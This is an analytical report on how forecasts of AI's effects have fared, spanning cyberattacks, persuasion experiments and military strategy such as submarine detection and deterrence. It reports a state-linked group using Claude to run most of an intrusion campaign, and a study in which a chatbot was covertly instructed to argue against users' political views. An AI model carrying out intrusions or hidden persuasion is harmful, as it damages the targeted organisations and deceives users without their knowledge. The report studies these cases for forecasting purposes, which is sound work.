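Forecasters expected AI to get better at hacking but underestimated how much. The median forecast in the 2025 survey was that scores on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, would rise by 27 percentage points, but they rose by 47. Epoch AI found that some respondents had ignored the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores for fear of attracting scrutiny. The median respondent also gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, and it did.

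In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It thought the more sophisticated uses of AI were unlikely before 2025 and would be limited to attackers with expertise and resources. This second forecast held up well. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude that September to try to break into about thirty organisations. Claude carried out most of the operation, and a few of the break-ins succeeded.

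The forecast about volume and impact is harder to score. In its annual review for 2025, the centre counted 204 nationally significant incidents in twelve months, up from 89 the year before, while the total number it handled hardly changed. So attacks that needed its help had become more serious but not more common. The figures don't show how many attackers used AI, or what they would have managed without it.

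### Persuasion in experiments and in ordinary use

Persuasion is the best-measured example of the gap between AI's capabilities and its effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite debaters. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours each, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a conversation about something unrelated did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

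Most of the AI's advantage came from writing longer replies faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

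A forecaster might infer from this that a company could swing an election by secretly instructing its chatbot to argue for one side. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a similar idea in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four ordinary weeks, they told the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users had an unaltered chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

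Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a ballot on the policy, those effects would have shifted the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points.

One reason is that the chatbot rarely argued its case. It raised the subject in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw it do so. Among people who received the hidden arguments because of the instruction, the estimated effect was about 0.068 standard deviations. Rarity therefore explains a factor of about two in the difference, and the remaining factor of about five must have other causes. The hidden arguments were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open ones. Their effect had also had time to fade. Hackenburg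 and colleagues found that the AI's effect in their experiments fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months.

The paid conversations resemble the bombing of the anchored *Ostfriesland*, which showed what bombs did to a ship but gave little evidence of how often aircraft would hit one at sea. Even Velez and colleagues had expected nearly every user in the hidden-persuasion group to encounter the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added suggested topics and economic news to the chatbot to give the subject more chances to come up.

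The result applies only to models instructed to persuade, and a company could train a model to do so instead. Even a one-point shift could decide a close election. But stronger efforts would be easier to notice. Users in the hidden-persuasion group already found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

Earlier warnings about elections were usually too vague to compare with these numbers. Velez and colleagues cite *Business Insider*, which warned in a May 2023 headline that the next election "can't handle a world powered by ChatGPT". Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI-made disinformation measurably changed the result of the 2024 American election, though they had little data on how it affected voters. The 2025 survey included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high, but OpenAI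 dropped the category before anyone could score the answers.

### Whether the errors point in opposite directions

Forecasts of AI's capabilities have more often been too low than too high, especially when made several years ahead. The overestimates, such as the one for the software-repair test in the 2025 survey, were small. Forecasts of AI's effects have erred in both directions. Forecasters overestimated public concern and the reach of hidden persuasion, but even those who expected faster progress than almost anyone else underestimated how much customers would pay for AI.

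The outcomes that forecasters overestimated also depended on things that better models could not quickly change. Replicator depended on factories, contracts and military units, and hidden persuasion depended on what users chose to talk about. Revenue also depends on other people's choices, but millions of customers could start paying for a chatbot within minutes. This explanation fits the cases, but with so few of them, it would be easy to find some explanation that fits.

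Only three forecasts of effects here have both a number and a known result: revenue, public concern, and how many users would encounter the hidden arguments. None is about the course of a war or the balance of power between states, and most forecasts on those subjects are for dates that have not yet arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has collected predictions about losses from cybercrime, harm caused by AI and the decline of democracy in large economies, which should eventually be checkable too.

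Some of the panel's other questions will be harder to settle because the answer depends on a vote. In one of them, forecasters estimate when most panel members will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, so they have to predict both the technology and other people's opinion of it. The Forecasting Research Institute has already had to correct its account of a question that worked in a similar way, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

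## Which of these errors recur in forecasts of AI's strategic impact

Most forecasts of AI's effect on the balance of power concern the 2030s, so nobody can score them yet, but we can compare their reasoning with that of the older military forecasts. A forecast that repeats an old error isn't necessarily wrong. For example, one that leaves out the enemy's response may still be right if the enemy responds too slowly to matter.

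### What the main forecasters expect

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that AI "could rupture the balance of power". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor. They think that if only one state had superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks), it could invent superweapons and gain a strategic monopoly, but they expect rivals to act before that happens. According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they foresee cyberattacks on data centres and possibly physical strikes on the computers and power supplies that AI needs.

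AI 2027, a 2025 scenario about AI speeding up its own development, puts China only a few months behind the United States as superintelligence approaches. It predicts that the leading country will gain a "decisive technological and military advantage" by default, and that the race will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, published in June 2026, gives a more specific mechanism for such an advantage. It argues that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold, and that a country with better AI might then be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

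Nikita Lalwani is less convinced that AI will undermine nuclear deterrence. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, she says that deterrence depends on a country's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. To remove that ability, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the country's nuclear weapons at once, cut its leaders off from their forces, or shoot down the missiles launched in response.

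In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's economic and social effects will take decades, though they don't use "normal" to mean unimportant. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and from the changes people must make to use those products well. Electricity is one of their models, because factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned the buildings and the work.

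RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, expects large but uneven changes. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) examines four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, the researchers favour large numbers of cheap robots and expect AI to help those who hide as well as those who search. They expect little change in the basic system of command, in which senior officers set objectives and local units decide how to reach them, because units at the front know things that headquarters doesn't.

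For OpenAI's *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures and found none who were confident they could predict AI's effects. Pruet and colleagues also decline to forecast dates, and they think much depends on whether AI's usefulness grows gradually with computing power or jumps at some threshold.

In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, written for the Hoover Institution, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) describe several ways technology can catch a government unprepared. A discovery may be new, come earlier than expected, be used in an unplanned way, spread unexpectedly fast or combine with something else. They think failing to foresee an invention may be less dangerous than failing to foresee its unplanned uses and long-term effects. This fits Wise's finding that people predicted technical change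 better than its consequences.

### Undersea sensing and missile submarines

The United States, Britain, France and Russia all keep nuclear missiles on submarines because submarines are hard to find. Hendrycks and colleagues list a "transparent ocean", in which submarines could no longer hide, among the developments that could upset deterrence. Pruet and colleagues consider a similar scenario, in which by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast. Before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines first deploys, they write, undersea sensing would be fifty years beyond what the navy would otherwise have faced when that submarine retired.

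Someone could easily turn this illustration into a forecast. The table divides that forecast into the five questions and shows where the submarines' owner could adapt.

| Question | What the forecast needs | Where adaptation enters |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Sensors that pick out a submerged submarine from natural noise at a useful distance | Designers make submarines quieter or less magnetic |
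| Timing | Tenfold faster progress from 2030 and a working network by about 2040 | AI speeds up research on hiding too |
| Role | Constant tracking across whole oceans, not just searches of small areas | Submarines patrol near home, under ice or in noisy water |
| Direct effect | Nearly every missile submarine located at the same time | The owner uses decoys or jamming, or destroys sensors |
| Strategic effect | The owner can no longer count on being able to retaliate | The owner builds more land missiles or prepares to fire before an attack lands |

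There is some evidence that AI could help detect submarines. Researchers have long used it to separate a submarine's magnetic signal from background noise and combine different kinds of sensor data. Pruet and colleagues add that AI might help find superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea. But they acknowledge that nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

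Large gains in sensitivity also bring much smaller gains in range. Far from a steel hull, its magnetic field weakens with roughly the cube of the distance, so a detector must be 1,000 times as sensitive to reach ten times as far. If today's detector reaches 1 kilometre and a new one reaches 10, covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean with fixed detectors would still take about 32,000 of them, down from 3.2 million (10,000,000 ÷ (π × 10²) ≈ 32,000). The calculation ignores overlaps, natural noise and drones, which could search a larger area by moving.

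The timing arithmetic is sound but depends heavily on the assumed tenfold speedup. Ten years of tenfold progress from 2030 would equal a century at the old rate, so sensing in 2040 would reach the level otherwise expected in 2130. The last Columbia-class submarine should serve until the mid-2080s, which accounts for the gap of about fifty years. With a threefold speedup, sensing in 2040 would reach only the level otherwise expected in 2060, well within the submarine's planned life.

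Sea trials could limit the acceleration. If trials take up a tenth of a research programme's time and AI does everything else ten times faster, the whole programme goes only 5.3 times faster (1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/10) ≈ 5.3). That would bring sensing in 2040 to roughly the level expected at the end of the last submarine's life, with no fifty-year gap. If trials take up half the time, the programme goes only 1.8 times faster. Cheap robots might allow many trials at once, so it could go faster than either figure.

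Finding one submarine would be a much smaller achievement than making a nuclear attack safe for the attacker. According to pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, such an attack must destroy almost all of the enemy's silos, mobile launchers and missile submarines. Suppose eight submarines are at sea and the attacker has an independent 90 percent chance of destroying each one. It would destroy all eight only 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). Against Britain, which keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and normally has one on patrol, the same attacker would succeed 90 percent of the time. The strategic effect would therefore differ greatly between countries.

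The Cold War gives some idea of how a country adapts when its submarines can be tracked. From the 1960s, American listening devices on the seabed could often track noisy Soviet missile submarines. The Soviet Union developed missiles that could reach the United States from waters near its own coast, where its navy could protect the submarines, and later built quieter submarines. It also had more than a thousand missiles on land. The American advantage in finding submarines therefore did not make a first strike safe.

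Adaptation could be harder next time because a navy may update its sensors and software every few months but keeps a hull for about forty years. Pruet and colleagues are right that no armed force has experience planning for such a change. Their example is weaker as a forecast because it assumes that AI speeds up only the search for submarines. If AI made all naval science ten times faster, the people designing decoys and quieter submarines would benefit too. LawAI warns that countries afraid of losing their ability to retaliate would take great risks to keep it, so even a sensing network that never worked well could make a crisis more dangerous.

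### Expecting a technical lead to decide the outcome

AI 2027 comes closest to Douhet's mistake of treating a direct effect as a strategic one. Better AI may produce better weapons, but "effective surrender" also requires a government to give up. AI 2027's list of possible endings omits a long, hostile standoff, unless that counts as a deal. Roughly that kind of standoff followed the first Soviet bomb.

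The scenario could be defended on the grounds that superintelligence, unlike a bomber or a missile, would keep inventing new weapons. This is a strong answer to York's warning about the fallacy of the last move, since the leader would also be faster at every later move. If research ran at ten times its normal speed, a six-month lead would equal about five years of normal progress. But the four-year American monopoly on the bomb did not make Stalin give up eastern Europe. Even a five-year lead may not be decisive if the leader is unwilling to use it or needs years to build what its AI designs. The scenario therefore resembles Douhet's forecast moderately in its claim about military advantage and strongly in its claim about surrender.

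Hardly any current forecasters expect AI to end war, the way Tesla expected his boat to. The experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed were more worried about "riskless warfare", in which machines replace soldiers and leaders find it politically easier to fight.

### Whether the forecasts allow for adaptation

Hendrycks and colleagues clearly avoid this error, because rivals' countermoves are central to their argument. The AI Frontiers article comes closer to it. It discusses countermeasures but predicts that countries with weaker AI will build them too slowly. That prediction has some support, because many defences are large physical projects.

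A forecast based on falling costs needs real figures for both sides, because the outcome may depend on which side has the cheaper task. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker must spend $100 million to find and destroy each missile launcher, and a defender can build a convincing decoy for $5 million. If AI cuts the attacker's cost to $10 million, the decoy is still cheaper, even if the defender's costs don't fall. If a decoy costs $20 million instead, the attacker has the advantage.

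RAND's team expects armies to use AI to manage decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed to avoid satellites. War on the Rocks' *Military Deception* (2019) had already raised the possibility that deception would be AI's most important military use. ScienceBlog reports a mathematical argument for this: combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", meaning nobody knows a method that always solves large cases quickly. But computers often find good approximate answers to such problems, which weakens the argument. RAND also argues, more convincingly, that even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information that its sensors never collected.

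People have already fooled some military AI by simple means. Lin describes a recognition system, trained on how people walk, that was supposed to guard a perimeter. Marines got past it by hiding under cardboard boxes, holding a small tree in front of them and turning somersaults for more than 1,000 feet. More training data might fix these weaknesses, so the test is weak evidence about later systems, but it shows that an opponent's first countermeasure may cost very little.

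### Numbers from thin evidence

RAND's case for cheap robots uses Lanchester's square law. In ScienceBlog's example, 300 excellent fighters, each nine times as effective as an opponent, meet 950 cheaper drones. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left. The factor of nine comes from a single comparison of a German jet with an American propeller fighter in 1945. RAND's analysts suggest it is probably about the largest advantage anyone could have over a capable modern enemy.

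This resembles the Air Staff's use of sixteen raids, but RAND has a good reply. It estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter. Under the square law, the J-20 would have to be about 22 times as effective (4.7²) to offset its higher price, so RAND's conclusion could hold despite a large error in the factor of nine.

The predicted drone victory is less likely to hold if the square law itself is wrong. If the drones arrive in two groups of 475, the fighters defeat both and have about 200 left. If strength is proportional to numbers rather than to their square, the fighters win with a strength of 2,700 against the drones' 950. ScienceBlog writes that the swarm wins "every time", which is true only if all the drones can fight at once. The air battles of 1917 showed that aircraft with different jobs seldom can.

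Lin describes a clearer case of a narrow sample, an experimental American target-recognition system that developers trained on images of a single missile seen at an angle. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence. A forecast of its wartime performance based on that reported confidence would have been badly wrong.

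### How far China lags, and whose timetable applies

American policymakers have already repeated the error of assuming that a rival must follow their own timetable. They had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale, and were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. American export controls had restricted China's access to the best chips, but Langan Riekhof and Lin explain that Chinese engineers wrote software that made better use of the chips they had. Most AI researchers were not surprised, because Chinese publications and patents had shown the progress.

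This strongly resembles the CIA's estimate of the Soviet bomb. In both cases, analysts knew that a rival was short of something important and underestimated its ability to get around the shortage. Officials who had expected China to fall behind could reply that the controls still raised its costs, but that is a weaker claim than their original forecast. Langan Riekhof and Lin say the Soviet bomb came at least five years earlier than intelligence had expected, but the CIA memorandum they cite was wrong by less than four years.

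These forecasters estimate that China is only slightly behind, but their estimates are imprecise. The "few months" in AI 2027 is part of a scenario, not a measurement. Pruet and colleagues write only that a few countries produce the most advanced models and that many groups are "not far behind". Anyone can test a published model, whereas the CIA in 1949 could not examine the Soviet bomb project. But American and Chinese companies may have stronger unreleased models.

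A lag of a few months also matters more when progress is fast. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found for public models, a three-month lag is a difference in task length of about 1.8 times, and a six-month lag is a difference of about 3.2 times.

Neither estimate measures how well an army uses AI, and a country with slightly worse models could be ahead in using them or years behind. RAND (2026) studied Chinese military publications and found that China's leadership treats AI as central to its aim of matching or surpassing American forces by mid-century. Such publications are better evidence of intentions than of ability.

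Narayanan and Kapoor may make a similar error by taking their timetable from electricity. They could answer that people and institutions cause most of the delay and have not become faster. Danzig made a similar point to Pruet and colleagues when he compared an armed force that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". But wars can speed up adoption. Ukrainian soldiers turned hobbyists' drones into scouts and small bombers, and Britain built its first chain of radar stations within about four years of the first test. The resemblance to the earlier error is moderate, since adoption may take decades in most of an economy but less time in an army that is losing.

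### Old roles, norms and side effects

RAND's four contests only weakly resemble the error of fitting a new tool to old roles. Armies have always had to hide, search and command, and RAND's team could argue that these contests will continue whatever the technology. They also warn against adding AI to existing methods without changing the methods. Pruet and colleagues suggest a use that fits the four contests less well. AI might work out a state's secrets from public information, or rediscover a secret technique by doing the science again. British codebreakers discovered an important type of encryption years before outsiders published it, which shows that outsiders can discover a secret without stealing it.

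Some existing uses are also less dramatic than most forecasts. Lin describes an American system that predicts part failures across a fleet of more than 3,000 aircraft, and another that helps satellites detect missile launches. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests judging a military revolution by changes in equipment, tactics and organisation as well as technology. These systems are useful, but they are not yet revolutionary by that standard.

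AI forecasters tend to make the opposite mistake about norms from the British admirals. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the view that powerful states would threaten to sabotage a rival's most dangerous AI projects. There are precedents for sabotage, but they involve targets without nuclear weapons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and a computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges. American officials discussed attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb and attacking China's bomb project in the 1960s, but the United States did neither.

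Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that a threat may work without an attack, and that superintelligence would frighten governments more than a first atomic bomb did. The second point shows how forecasts can affect what happens. Suppose a government expects 50 units of harm from launching a preventive attack, 10 from a rival's gradual lead and 100 from a decisive lead. Attacking looks less harmful than waiting if the government puts the chance of a decisive lead above 44 percent, because 10 + 90 × 0.44 ≈ 50. An exaggerated forecast could therefore lead a government to start a war it would otherwise have avoided.

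Other writers also expect little from existing rules. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection Perry World House published with RAND, calls traditional arms control ill-suited to artificial general intelligence and proposes an "AI cartel" instead. So far, few people who write about AI and strategy share the admirals' faith in established rules.

Failing to foresee side effects is the hardest error to check for, because a forecast can't be faulted for missing an effect that nobody has noticed yet. RAND's team mentions a side effect that resembles the cyber vulnerability O'Hanlon missed. They hope AI will help defenders by writing software with fewer flaws, but they note that an enemy who took over an AI system guarding a network could gain access to everything on it.

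### What makes AI different

The older technologies were mostly machines with a few main uses. AI can do many kinds of mental work, and Lin notes that its supporters value it chiefly as a way to coordinate other equipment. Forecasters therefore have many more uses to consider, which makes errors about roles and side effects more likely. Pruet and colleagues think the largest effects may be indirect. They compare AI with the marine chronometer, a clock that its makers intended for trade but that also extended the reach of European navies by letting ships find their longitude.

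AI spreads more easily than the atomic bomb. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) finds that governments control physical things much better than nonphysical ones. A country had to mine uranium and build factories to make a bomb, but anyone can copy a published AI method, and a thief could copy a whole model. Some American policymakers expected to keep their nuclear monopoly for the foreseeable future. Expecting to keep a lead in AI would be even less safe, unless that lead came mainly from chips and data centres, which are physical. Forecasters are therefore more likely to underestimate how soon a rival will catch up in software than in computing power.

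Private companies build most advanced AI, and they want customers to know what it can do. Secrecy should therefore cause fewer errors about feasibility than it did with the bomb, although DeepSeek shows that officials can miss public evidence. But commercial interest encourages errors, because companies that sell AI to armed forces gain from large claims, as Marconi and Tesla did. Demonstrating a product also doesn't provide the missing evidence about strategic effects. For example, showing that a model finds software flaws doesn't show what a government would do after a cyberattack.

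The largest difference is that AI may speed up its own development, the design of weapons and the search for countermeasures. If both sides speed up equally, a countermeasure that once took ten years to invent might take one, but the next weapon would also arrive sooner. If only the leader speeds up, the ten-year countermeasure may come too late. This makes it riskier to assume either that a rival will adapt in time just because earlier rivals did, or that it will fail. Both sides would still need time to build what they design. In 1917 Britain kept itself fed largely by changing how it used ships and flour it already had, which took months. A country that had to replace its missile submarines would need decades, unless AI also made shipyards much faster.
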